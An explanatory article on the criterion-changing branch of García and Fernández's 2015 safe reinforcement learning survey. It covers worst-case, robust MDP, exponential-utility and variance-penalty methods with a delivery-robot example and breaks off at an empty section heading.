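# Changing the objective to make reinforcement learning safe: the first branch of García and Fernández's 2015 survey

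## What do García and Fernández mean by changing the optimization criterion?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that scores the result of each action. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some errors do too much damage, such as crashing a helicopter or bankrupting a business. To reduce the risk of such errors, a designer can change the optimization criterion, which is the quantity the agent tries to maximize, or keep the criterion and change how the agent explores. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the field by that choice, and the methods that change the criterion form the first of their two branches.

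### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel from a depot to a door. It can reach the door in two moves along a narrow ledge above a stairwell, or in three through a safe corridor. On the ledge, the robot slips once in a hundred crossings and falls down the stairs. Delivering the parcel earns a reward of 100, a fall earns −500 and ends the trip, and every other move earns 0.

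Researchers model a task like this as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states (the depot, the ledge, the stretches of corridor, the door, the foot of the stairs), actions, the probability of each next state, and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so how the robot reached the ledge doesn't affect its chance of slipping. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Only two policies matter here, "take the ledge" and "take the corridor".

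The return of a trip is the sum of its rewards, each discounted according to how late it comes:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a parcel delivered over the ledge is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, and a parcel delivered through the corridor, one move later, is worth 81. A fall is worth −450. Discounting is the robot's only reason to hurry. Without it, the ledge would average 94 and the corridor 100.

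The robot does not know the chance of slipping, so it has to learn from its trips. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is a standard way of doing this, and several methods in the first branch are modifications of it. The agent keeps a table with one cell for every pair of state $s$ and action $a$. The number in the cell, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move, which brings a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, the agent corrects one cell:

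$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the cell's current value and the new estimate from the latest move. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap the agent closes in each update.

Suppose all cells start at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The first successful crossing raises the ledge's cell from 0 to 10. On the next trip, turning onto the ledge brings no immediate reward, but it leads to a state now valued at 10, so the cell for that turn rises to 0.9. Value spreads back from the door to the depot this way, one move at a time. If the robot keeps trying both routes and the step size shrinks suitably over time, the cell for turning onto the ledge settles at 84.6 and the cell for the corridor at 81.

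The danger comes from continuing to try both routes. Many agents explore with a rule called ε-greedy, under which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest value in the table. The rule does not distinguish harmless experiments from ruinous ones.

### The best average can still be a bad bet

Ordinary reinforcement learning ranks policies by expected return alone. In symbols, it looks for

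$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi(R) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Bigr)$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of all policies and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that can happen under policy $\pi$. This is the risk-neutral criterion. The name fits because the formula ignores the spread of the returns and everything else about their distribution except the mean.

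The corridor always gives the robot a return of 81. The ledge gives a return of 90 with 99% probability and −450 with 1% probability, for an average of 84.6. The risk-neutral criterion therefore favors the ledge, and a robot that follows this optimal policy for 100 deliveries has about a 63% chance of falling at least once. If 500 is an accurate penalty for a fall and the robot can get up again, the ledge may be the right choice. If the fall wrecks the robot, it can't make later trips to offset the loss.

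The designer could instead raise the penalty for a fall. Once it exceeds 900, the corridor has the better average. But that threshold depends on the slip probability and the discount factor, and the designer may know neither well. If the robot slipped half as often, the threshold would be 1,900. Changing the criterion leaves the rewards as they are and changes the rule for comparing the two routes.

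### The survey and its first branch

García and Fernández, both at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, published the survey in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in August 2015. They wrote that the field had no established taxonomy, which it seemed to need because researchers defined risk differently. Some used the word for the variance of the return, others for its worst possible value, and others for the probability of reaching an error state, which is a state that is dangerous or undesirable to enter, such as a crash.

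García and Fernández needed a broad definition of safe reinforcement learning, and theirs is loose. They define it as learning policies that maximize expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance "and/or respect safety constraints during the learning and/or deployment processes". Because of the second "and/or", a method can qualify even if it crashes many robots in training, provided that its final policy is safe. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the agent satisfies its constraints during both training and deployment. The 2015 definition also fits poorly with the survey's own first branch, because it refers to maximizing expected return, while several methods in that branch maximize something else.

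The survey also uses the word "return" slightly loosely. It defines the return as the *expected* discounted sum of rewards, but its formula gives the discounted sum itself, without the expectation, and the next definition then takes the expectation of that sum. The two definitions fit together only if the return is the sum that a single trip produces and the expected return is its average. The difference matters because a criterion that accounts for risk needs the whole spread of returns.

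The first branch has four groups:

- The worst-case criterion ranks policies by the return in the worst case considered. The ledge then scores −450 and the corridor 81.
- A risk-sensitive criterion combines return and risk in a single objective, with a parameter that sets the attitude to risk.
- The constrained criterion maximizes expected return among only those policies that meet stated limits, for instance at most one fall per 1,000 trips.
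- A short remainder takes in measures from finance, such as value-at-risk, and methods that estimate the whole distribution of the return.

The last group is something of an afterthought. The survey's overview lists four groups, but the introduction to the detailed discussion lists only the first three. Later authors have kept the scheme but sometimes classify methods differently. For example, Kushwaha and colleagues count conditional value-at-risk (the average return over a given worst fraction of outcomes) as a risk-sensitive measure, whereas García and Fernández put an algorithm based on it in the last group.

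### Where the border runs

Methods in the second branch keep the ordinary criterion and change how the agent explores. Some give the agent prior knowledge or a teacher's demonstrations, some let a teacher step in with advice, and some use a measure of risk to guide exploration. This branch includes García and Fernández's own 2012 method, in which the agent follows a teacher's action whenever its current state is too far from any state it already knows.

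The two branches overlap. An agent mostly chooses actions by their estimated values, so changing the criterion also changes how it explores. A robot that judges the ledge by its worst outcome will stop crossing it after one fall. For this reason, García and Fernández write that the second category "includes the first". They put a method in the first branch if the designer has added some form of risk to the criterion itself, and in the second if the criterion is unchanged.

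Constrained methods are a hard case for this test. They still maximize expected return, so the criterion is arguably unchanged, and García and Fernández concede that these methods could be classed under exploration. They put them in the first branch because they consider adding constraints enough of a change to count as transforming the criterion. That reason alone is close to a stipulation. They give a better argument later in the survey, where they compare constraints with a method by Gehring and Precup that steers exploration by "controllability". That method gives a state and action a lower score if their temporal-difference errors have been large, and adds the score to their value in the table when the agent picks an action.

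With the controllability score, the delivery robot crosses the ledge less often while it learns. But the score stays outside the value table, so the table can still settle at 84.6 for the ledge against 81, and a user who switches the score off gets a robot that takes the ledge. A limit of one fall per 1,000 trips rules out the ledge permanently. García and Fernández draw a similar distinction: a method that directs exploration introduces only a bias, whereas a constrained method must meet its constraints, even if some of them allow a fixed probability of violation. On this reading, constrained methods belong in the first branch because the constraint changes which policy counts as best.

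The boundaries between categories within the first branch are also blurred. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) proposes Q(κ), a variant of Q-learning for systems where an attacker or a fault may occasionally take control. The agent values the next state as a mixture of its best and worst actions there, weighted by the probability that it has lost control. The paper places Q(κ) between two of the survey's categories, the worst case when the MDP's parameters are uncertain and the weighted sum of return and risk, depending on what the other controller is trying to do. It also calls Q(κ) comparable to a rule that Gaskett published in 2003, and the two update targets have the same form. Yet the survey puts Gaskett's rule in a third category, the worst case under chance in the environment itself. The categories seem to reflect how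 a researcher motivated a method as much as what the method computes.

### A safe policy at the end, or safety along the way

Suppose a designer gives the delivery robot a criterion under which the corridor is the best route. The robot still starts with an empty table, so unless someone tells it about the stairs, it has to fall to learn that falling is bad. It may have to fall many times before its estimates are any good, so the learning is unsafe even though the finished policy is safe.

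García and Fernández think this is true of most of the first branch. The researchers who developed the worst-case and risk-sensitive methods mostly wanted the final policy to be safe and gave little thought to safety during learning. For example, Geibel and Wysotzki's risk-sensitive method estimates the probability that a policy ends in an error state. The agent has to visit error states repeatedly before the estimate is accurate enough for it to avoid them. García and Fernández consider constrained methods the exception, because an agent that explores only among policies that meet the limits also explores more safely.

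How much this matters depends on where the learning takes place. In a simulator, falls are harmless, and García and Fernández grant that if only the final policy counts, the exploration strategy is "not so relevant from a safety point of view". But they doubt that simulators are enough. Heavy optimization tends to exploit a simulator's simplifications, and what a robot learned there often fails to carry over to the real machine. Some learning then has to happen on the robot itself, where each fall does damage.

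In 2015, García and Fernández suggested combining the branches as an area for future research. The agent would ask a teacher for help in unfamiliar states during the early trips, while an estimate like Geibel and Wysotzki's slowly became reliable and took over the long-term avoidance of risk. Researchers have since begun using the underlying distinction to describe algorithms. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui mark whether each method guarantees safety during training or only after it has converged.

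### The first branch as it stood in 2015

Near the end of the survey, García and Fernández classify most of the methods they discuss by type of learner, problem size, notion of risk and exploration strategy. Ten entries belong to the first branch. In the table below, a model-free learner is one that, like Q-learning, learns from the rewards it receives without first estimating the transition probabilities.

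| Group | Methods listed | Model-free | Large or continuous states | Large or continuous actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk-sensitive | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Constrained | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

The list has only ten entries and is incomplete. It omits the group of other criteria, the work on uncertain transition probabilities, and the founding work on exponential utility. Much of the missing work assumes a known model, so the share of model-free methods in the branch was probably below nine in ten.

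The single entry for large or continuous actions looks like a mistake. It refers to *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* by Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), which the survey cites as Castro et al. They assume a finite set of actions. In their experiment, a portfolio problem, the investor chooses only whether to put a fixed fraction of the available cash into an asset that cannot be sold before it matures. The state is continuous and consists of the fractions held in each kind of asset and the current deviation of the interest rate. With that entry corrected, none of the ten methods had been used on a task with continuous actions, such as setting a motor's torque or a helicopter's controls. In the second branch, the survey lists eight of twenty entries as having large or continuous spaces of both states and actions.

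## What does an agent do when it optimizes for the worst case?

The worst-case criterion can make an agent much more or less cautious, depending on which cases the designer considers. García and Fernández put two approaches under this name. In methods for inherent uncertainty, the designer considers every outcome that chance could produce, even when the designer knows the environment's probabilities exactly. In methods for parameter uncertainty, the designer considers every set of probabilities that the environment might plausibly have.

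### The worst that chance can do

Under inherent uncertainty, the agent looks for

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \min_{w \in \Omega^\pi} R(w)$$

where $\Omega^\pi$ contains every trajectory (sequence of states and actions) that can occur under policy $\pi$, and $R(w)$ is the return along trajectory $w$. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this minimax criterion to a field that had mostly ignored risk, and warned that the expected value can be a treacherous guide to decisions.

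García and Fernández reproduce an example from Heger with three states and two policies, π and μ. Policy π has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and μ has 310 + 2γ, so a risk-neutral agent picks π. In the worst case, π returns only 44 + 2γ, while μ still returns 310 + 2γ. A minimax agent therefore picks μ, accepting an expected return one point lower for a worst-case return 266 points higher. It would still pick μ if π averaged 3,000, because it compares only the worst returns.

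An outcome's probability doesn't affect this ranking unless it is zero. The delivery robot's ledge scores −450 whether the robot slips once in a hundred crossings or once in a million.

Heger also gave a learning algorithm for the criterion, Q̂-learning. It replaces the Q-learning update with

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Bigl(\hat{Q}(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\Bigr)$$

After each move, the agent compares the cell's current value with the new estimate and keeps the lower of the two, so a cell's value can fall but never rise. Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describes the table as a memory of the worst sample so far. The update needs no step size because it doesn't average anything, but the cells have to start above their true values. If they started at 0, the corridor's cell would stay at 0, although the corridor is worth 81.

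Suppose instead that all the robot's cells start at 100. Successful trips lower the cell for turning onto the ledge to 90 and the cell for the corridor to 81, so the robot prefers the ledge. Then it falls, and the cell for crossing drops straight to −500. The next time the robot turns onto the ledge, the cell for that turn drops to −450. No number of safe crossings can raise either cell again. In ordinary Q-learning with a step size of 0.1, the same fall would lower the crossing's cell from about 94 to about 35, and later successes would raise it again. A faulty sensor that reported a fall by mistake would also permanently lower values in the Q̂ table.

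The algorithm has a sound theoretical basis. *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) extended many of the standard theoretical results about learning in MDPs to a wider class of problems that includes MDPs under a worst-case criterion. Doubts about the algorithm concern how the resulting policies behave.

### Gaskett's cliff

In 2003, Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in a cliff world, where an agent must reach a goal without going over an edge and its moves have random results. The agent always took the action with the highest estimate. According to García and Fernández, the agent did not reach the goal, and Gaskett found Q̂-learning so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

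If any move can send the agent the wrong way, every route past the cliff could end in a fall. In the worst case, then, walking toward the goal is no better than dithering. If future penalties are discounted, it may even be worse, because dithering postpones the fall. In some grid worlds, all policies have the same worst case, so the criterion can't rank them.

Gaskett proposed a compromise, which uses a weight $k$ between 0 and 1:

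$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl[\,r + \gamma\bigl((1-k)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + k\min_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr) - Q(s,a)\Bigr]$$

García and Fernández print this update without the final $-\,Q(s,a)$. That must be a slip, because each successful crossing would then add 10 to the crossing's cell and the value would grow without limit. Klima and colleagues include the subtraction, and Tosatto writes the update in an equivalent averaging form.

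With $k = 0$ this is ordinary Q-learning. At the other extreme, $k = 1$, Gaskett's update takes the minimum over the agent's own next actions, whereas Heger's minimax algorithm takes it over what chance might do, so García and Fernández aren't quite right to say that the two are the same. On the ledge, the delivery robot has only one action, to keep going. The best and worst actions there are the same, so the crossing's cell settles at its average of 94 for every value of $k$. The values of the two routes therefore stay as they were under Q-learning, and the robot takes the ledge even at $k = 1$. Tosatto says more generally that the method doesn't truly optimize the worst case, though it works better in practice.

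In a cliff world, the update makes the agent cautious because one of the actions available beside the edge is to step over it. García and Fernández report that at $k = 0.5$, Gaskett's agent was as pessimistic as the Q̂-learning agent but reached the goal in some cases.

That result is weak evidence about smaller weights. If the weight is the chance of losing control, as in the Q(κ) of Klima and colleagues, an agent with $k = 0.5$ plans as if an adversary had a 50% chance of taking over each move. Under that assumption, the agent's chance of getting through ten moves undisturbed is about 0.1%. With $k = 0.05$, it would be about 60%.

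Heger had suggested a different remedy in 1994. The α-value of a policy is the worst return that remains after ignoring sufficiently rare outcomes (here α is a probability, not the step size). If the designer ignores the worst 2% of outcomes, the robot's fall is left out and the ledge scores 90. If the designer ignores only the worst 0.5%, the fall counts and the ledge scores −450. An outcome counts either fully or not at all, and the severity of an ignored outcome doesn't affect the score. The threshold also applies to a single trip, so a risk small enough to ignore once can add up to a likely fall over many trips.

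### When the probabilities are in doubt

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action that gives a reward of 8 and a risky one that gives −10 with probability $p$ and 10 otherwise. The risky action gives 10 − 20$p$ on average, so it is the better choice if $p$ is below 0.1. At $p$ = 0.05, its average reward is 9.

Minimax over outcomes gives the risky action a score of −10 for any $p$ above zero. A designer who is unsure of $p$ could instead score the action by its lowest plausible average. If $p$ may be as high as 0.2, that average is 6 and the agent should choose the safe action. If $p$ is at most 0.08, the lowest average is 8.4 and the agent should choose the risky action.

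A robust MDP applies this reasoning to a whole sequence of decisions. The designer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition probabilities, and the agent maximizes its expected return under the worst member of the set:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}(R)$$

The expectation is still there, so the agent averages over luck and is pessimistic only about the model.

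Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed how to solve such problems with a modified form of dynamic programming, the standard method for MDPs with known probabilities. They write it for costs. In terms of rewards, it works as follows:

1. Give every state a provisional value.
2. For each state and action, search the uncertainty set for the next-state probabilities that give the lowest average of the current values.
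3. Discount that average and add the immediate reward.
4. Give each state the total for its best action as its new value.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the values barely change.

The values converge to the solution of

$$V(s) = \max_a \Bigl[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Bigr]$$

Only step 2 differs from the ordinary method. This is planning and involves no trial and error, but somebody has to supply the set.

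### Building the set from data

Nilim and El Ghaoui build the set from counts. Suppose someone has tried an action many times in a state and recorded how often each next state followed. Call these frequencies $f$. The likelihood model admits every distribution $p$ that makes the recorded data reasonably likely, which is the same as requiring

$$D(f \,\|\, p) = \sum_j f(j) \log \frac{f(j)}{p(j)} \le c$$

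$D$ is the relative entropy (or Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The designer chooses the limit $c$ so that the set contains the true distribution with the desired confidence.

In the example with the risky action, five failures in 100 trials give an estimate of $p$ = 0.05. A 95% likelihood set then reaches up to about 0.104, so the worst-case value is 7.9 and the agent chooses the safe action. With 50 failures in 1,000 trials, the estimate is the same, but the additional data narrow the set so that it reaches only to about 0.065. The worst-case value rises to 8.7, and the agent takes the risky action.

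The relative-entropy model swaps the two distributions and requires $D(p \,\|\, q) \le c$ for some reference distribution $q$. The swap matters for outcomes that have never happened. After 50 crossings without a fall, a likelihood set still allows some chance of falling, but a relative-entropy set would exclude any chance of it if $q$ gave a fall zero probability. Nilim and El Ghaoui therefore require every entry of $q$ to be positive, so a designer who uses observed frequencies as the reference has to add some probability for accidents that haven't happened yet.

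Nilim and El Ghaoui advise against giving each probability its own interval, because intervals can represent statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies. They also find that their own sets add little computation. Step 2 reduces to minimizing a function of one variable, which a simple bisection search can do. In a discounted problem without a time limit, the extra work grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

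This efficiency depends on an assumption called rectangularity. Researchers describe a robust MDP as a game in which the agent picks actions and "nature" picks probabilities, and under rectangularity nature picks them separately for each state. Suppose a drone has to fly past two buildings, and a west wind is dangerous at the first and an east wind at the second. The wind blows from only one direction on a given day, but nature can choose the dangerous wind at each building, so the drone plans for a combination that can't occur.

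The worst-case transition probabilities may also change over time. For problems with a fixed number of steps, Nilim and El Ghaoui found that the more natural version, in which the probabilities stay fixed, seemed hard to solve, so they solve the version with changing probabilities instead. This gives a pessimistic bound on the result for fixed probabilities. In discounted problems, the gap between the two versions vanishes as the number of steps grows.

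### Larger problems

Dynamic programming visits every state, so it fails when there are too many. Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table of values with a weighted sum of state features and estimated the weights from sampled trajectories. As far as they knew, this was the first attempt to scale up robust MDPs.

Tamar and colleagues tested a worst-case method on an American put option, a contract that lets its owner sell an asset at a set price by a certain date. The owner must repeatedly decide whether to sell or wait. In the simulation, the asset's price rose or fell by a fixed factor at each step. The researchers estimated the probability of a rise from a limited number of price histories and put a confidence interval around it. They compared a policy based on the estimate with a robust policy based on the worst probability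 in the interval. Over 200 repetitions, the robust policy earned more in the bad runs and less in the good ones. The difference grew with the uncertainty, which depended on the amount of data and the confidence level.

The method requires every transition in the uncertainty set to be less than 1/γ times as likely as it is under the process that generated the data. With γ = 0.9, the limit is about 1.11, and with γ = 0.99 it is about 1.01. This condition is severe, since raising a failure probability from 0.05 to 0.08 multiplies it by 1.6, which exceeds both limits. Tamar and colleagues concede that the condition may look restrictive. They exempt transitions that end the task, which helps greatly in option pricing, but they also show that the calculation can diverge if the condition fails in a single state.

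That obstacle lasted for more than a decade. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, point out that it is unclear how to check the condition efficiently, and that it can fail for sets based on divergences, such as relative entropy, whatever the discount factor. Later replacements required the uncertainty set to be very small. Li and colleagues avoid both restrictions by building the set from a finite number of complete models, such as a warehouse simulator run with low, normal and peak demand. Nature can mix these models, with weights that may differ from state to state.

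The designer can then control the pessimism by limiting the weights. Take two models of the risky action, one with $p$ = 0.05 and the other with $p$ = 0.2. If nature can mix them freely, the worst-case $p$ is 0.2 and the agent chooses the safe action. If nature can put at most a fifth of the weight on the bad model, the worst-case $p$ is 0.08 and the agent chooses the risky one.

With such sets, Li and colleagues prove that their method finds a policy within ε of the best using roughly 1/ε² samples, so halving the error takes about four times as many. Ordinary MDPs already need that many, so robustness doesn't worsen the rate. The states can be continuous, such as a drone's position and velocity, but the set of actions has to be finite. The method only has to draw samples from the models. Li and colleagues also explain that rectangularity is hard to give up because, without it, even evaluating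 one fixed policy is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

Other researchers use approximations without such guarantees. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes adversarial training, in which a second learner controls the environment's parameters and tries to minimize the agent's reward. The two learners take turns improving, and it is difficult to keep them evenly matched.

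### Is the criterion too pessimistic?

García and Fernández call the minimax criterion "too restrictive" because it takes account of severe but extremely rare events that may never occur. They say this in their discussion of inherent uncertainty, right after Gaskett's test, and don't make the same criticism of robust MDPs. Their evidence doesn't support extending it to the whole worst-case group.

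The charge is largely fair for minimax over outcomes. Almost any action in the real world could conceivably end in disaster, and minimax gives a remote danger the same weight as a likely one. The criterion makes sense mainly where a disaster is intolerable and some policy rules it out, as taking the corridor does for the robot.

In a robust MDP, the agent's pessimism depends on the set of transition models it considers. If the set contains only one model, the agent is risk-neutral. If the set allows any probabilities for the possible outcomes, the worst-case model puts all the weight on the worst outcome, which is the same as minimax over outcomes. The designer can choose a set between these extremes and use data to decide how large to make it. The guarantee holds only if the true probabilities lie in the set, so shrinking it to get bolder behavior also gives up some protection.

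A well-chosen set still doesn't protect the robot from bad luck. With a slip probability of $q$, the ledge is worth 90 − 540$q$, which beats the corridor's 81 as long as $q$ is below one in 60. If the designer thinks $q$ could be as high as one in 50, the robust robot takes the corridor. If the designer has watched enough crossings to be sure that $q$ is close to one in 100, the robust robot takes the ledge and falls about once in 100 trips. To prevent those falls within a robust MDP, the designer would have to enlarge the set beyond what the data support, and so express a dislike of risk as doubt about the model. The two are closely related, since maximizing an exponential utility, one of the risk-sensitive criteria, is equivalent to solving a certain robust MDP.

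## Can risk be weighed against reward in a single objective?

Risk-sensitive criteria combine return and risk in one score, and they differ mainly in how they define risk. Most define it by how much the return varies, but one defines it as the probability that the agent reaches an error state.

### Exponential utility

Howard and Matheson applied exponential utility to MDPs in 1972. Their criterion is

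$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl(e^{\beta R}\bigr)$$

When β is negative, a low return makes $e^{\beta R}$ large, so bad outcomes dominate the average. The logarithm and the division by β turn the result back into units of return. The score is the certain return that the agent would rate equal to the gamble. For β close to zero,

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl(e^{\beta R}\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_\pi(R) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(R) + O(\beta^2)$$

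Suppose an agent can have 10 for certain or an even chance of 0 or 22. The gamble has a mean of 11 and a variance of 121, so its score is roughly 11 + 60.5β, which falls to 10 near β = −0.0165. An agent with β = −0.01 takes the gamble, and one with β = −0.02 takes the 10.

García and Fernández contradict themselves about the sign of β. In their Definition 5, a positive β means risk aversion, but in their expansion of the exponential criterion, a negative β does. The expansion is right when the agent maximizes returns. A positive β means risk aversion when the agent minimizes costs, as in some of the work they cite, or when the designer subtracts β times the risk.

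García and Fernández also write that all the exponential methods associate risk with the variance of the return, but this holds only for β close to zero. On the delivery robot's ledge, which returns 90 with 99% probability and −450 otherwise, the variance is about 2,887. At β = −0.01, the mean-variance approximation gives the ledge a score of 70, while the exact score is −26. As β goes to minus infinity, the score approaches the worst outcome, which is −450 here. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) also notes this limit. So β alone covers the range from the risk-neutral criterion to minimax over outcomes.

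The link to robust MDPs, which García and Fernández credit to Osogami and to Moldovan and Abbeel, comes from an identity that *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (2025) gives for losses. For returns and negative β it reads

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}_P\bigl(e^{\beta R}\bigr) = \min_{Q} \Bigl[\, \mathbb{E}_Q(R) + \frac{1}{|\beta|} D(Q \,\|\, P) \Bigr]$$

Here nature may replace the true distribution $P$ with any other distribution $Q$, but doing so adds to the mean a penalty proportional to the relative entropy between them. In the example, at β = −0.0165, nature lowers the chance of winning 22 from 50% to about 41%. That cuts the mean from 11 to about 9, and the penalty of about 1 brings the total to 10. A risk-averse agent that knows the odds therefore behaves as a risk-neutral agent would if it suspected the odds were wrong.

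### Why learning with it was hard

García and Fernández, following Mihatsch and Neuneier, list two obstacles to using exponential utility in reinforcement learning. The best policy can change over time, and there was no obvious way to learn it without a model.

Discounting causes the changes over time. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so the agent treats a gamble at that step as if its risk parameter were $\beta\gamma^t$. Suppose an agent with β = −0.02 and γ = 0.9 faces the same choice between 10 and the gamble at every step. Its effective parameter is −0.02 at first, then −0.018, then −0.0162. It refuses the gamble at the first two steps and accepts it from then on.

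In 1975, Porteus avoided this by keeping the parameter fixed from step to step:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{\beta} \log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\beta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')}$$

Researchers now call this recursive entropic risk. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) proves that some policy that never changes over time is optimal for it. But the agent no longer maximizes the exponential utility of its discounted return. The two objectives differ in general, because the recursion raises an average to the power γ, while the direct objective averages the powers. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) treats them as the same. A later paper by three of the same researchers, *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026), corrects this and states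 that the objectives can rank policies differently. For tasks that end under every policy and have nonnegative rewards, it gives a bound on the gap that shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ.

Another option is to drop discounting. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) show in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* that a policy that doesn't change over time can maximize the exponential criterion for the undiscounted sum of rewards, provided the process eventually ends.

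Q-learning works because a single observed move is an unbiased sample of the average the agent wants. In Porteus's equation that average sits inside a logarithm, which makes learning difficult because the logarithm of a single sample is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the average. García and Fernández name Borkar as a notable exception, for a variant of Q-learning published in 2002. But Naskar and colleagues place that algorithm in the average-reward setting, where the agent maximizes its long-run reward per step without discounting, so the discounted problem remained open.

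Thoppe and colleagues give two algorithms for it. One keeps a running estimate of the average inside the logarithm and updates it faster than the value table. The other stores exponentials of the values, which moves the average outside the logarithm, so one observed move again gives an unbiased sample. Naskar and colleagues prove that both algorithms' errors shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of updates.

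Naskar and colleagues also tested the algorithms on a cliff walk, a grid of 4 by 12 squares where the reward is −30 for a fall and −1 for each step. The agent slips with 2% probability in the row beside the cliff and never in the top row. Ordinary Q-learning chose the short route along the edge, and so did the algorithm that stores exponentials with β = −0.0001. With β = −10, both new algorithms moved away from the edge. These results reveal little about how the algorithms behave between those two values of β. At β = −10, a 2% chance of losing 30 scores −29.6, almost the same as a certain loss of 30, so the agent is practically a minimax agent.

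Learning to be moderately cautious may also take a lot of data. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) attributes the difficulty of learning under this criterion to the way it exponentially amplifies rewards. For the delivery robot at β = −0.01, one fall counts as much in the average as 221 safe crossings. The robot's estimate for the ledge stays at 90 until the first fall, then swings widely with each new fall.

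### Penalizing variance

A designer can also subtract the variance directly:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \bigl[\, \mathbb{E}_\pi(R) - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_\pi(R) \,\bigr]$$

Markowitz proposed weighing expected return against variance for investment portfolios in 1952, and Sato and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning in 2002. García and Fernández object that variance doesn't account for fat tails, so it can understate the risk of rare disasters. They also object that it penalizes unexpectedly high returns as much as unexpectedly low ones.

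Comparing the ledge with its mirror image, a route that returns 79.2 with 99% probability and 619.2 otherwise, illustrates both objections. The two routes have the same mean, 84.6, and the same variance, so a variance penalty gives them the same score for every λ, even though the rare outcome is a ruinous fall on the ledge and a windfall on the other route. Exponential utility at β = −0.01 scores the ledge −26 and its mirror image 80. The variance penalty can also make an agent turn down a free chance of winning. At λ = 0.1, the gamble between 0 and 22 scores 11 − 12.1 = −1.1, so the agent prefers a certain 0.

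According to García and Fernández, Sato and colleagues assumed that returns follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Under that assumption the objections no longer apply, because the mean and variance fully describe the distribution, and the exponential criterion exactly equals the mean plus β/2 times the variance. But most returns aren't Gaussian, and the ledge's returns are far from it because they can take only two values.

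Variance also causes problems over several steps. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) describes a task where the agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. To eliminate all variance, it must choose 1 after receiving 0 and 0 after receiving 1, so it sometimes forgoes a reward just to keep its total at 1. It also has to remember what it has earned, since the current state alone doesn't determine the right choice.

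Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the general problem is NP-hard. In their construction, the task has a one-half probability of ending at once with a return of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through a series of states, choosing in each whether to gain or lose a given whole number. The variance of the return is zero only if the gains and losses cancel. Finding such choices means splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is a known NP-hard problem.

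This proof concerns a limit on variance together with a minimum mean, whereas García and Fernández cite it against the penalty. The same construction also works for the penalty. If the chosen numbers add up to $S$, the penalized score is $S/2 - \lambda S^2/4$, which is highest only when $S = 1/\lambda$. The agent then has to hit a given total, which is just as hard. Mannor and Tsitsiklis do give practical algorithms for rewards that are small whole numbers. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the problem as lacking an efficient approach for rewards accumulated over a fixed number of steps.

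### Reweighting surprises

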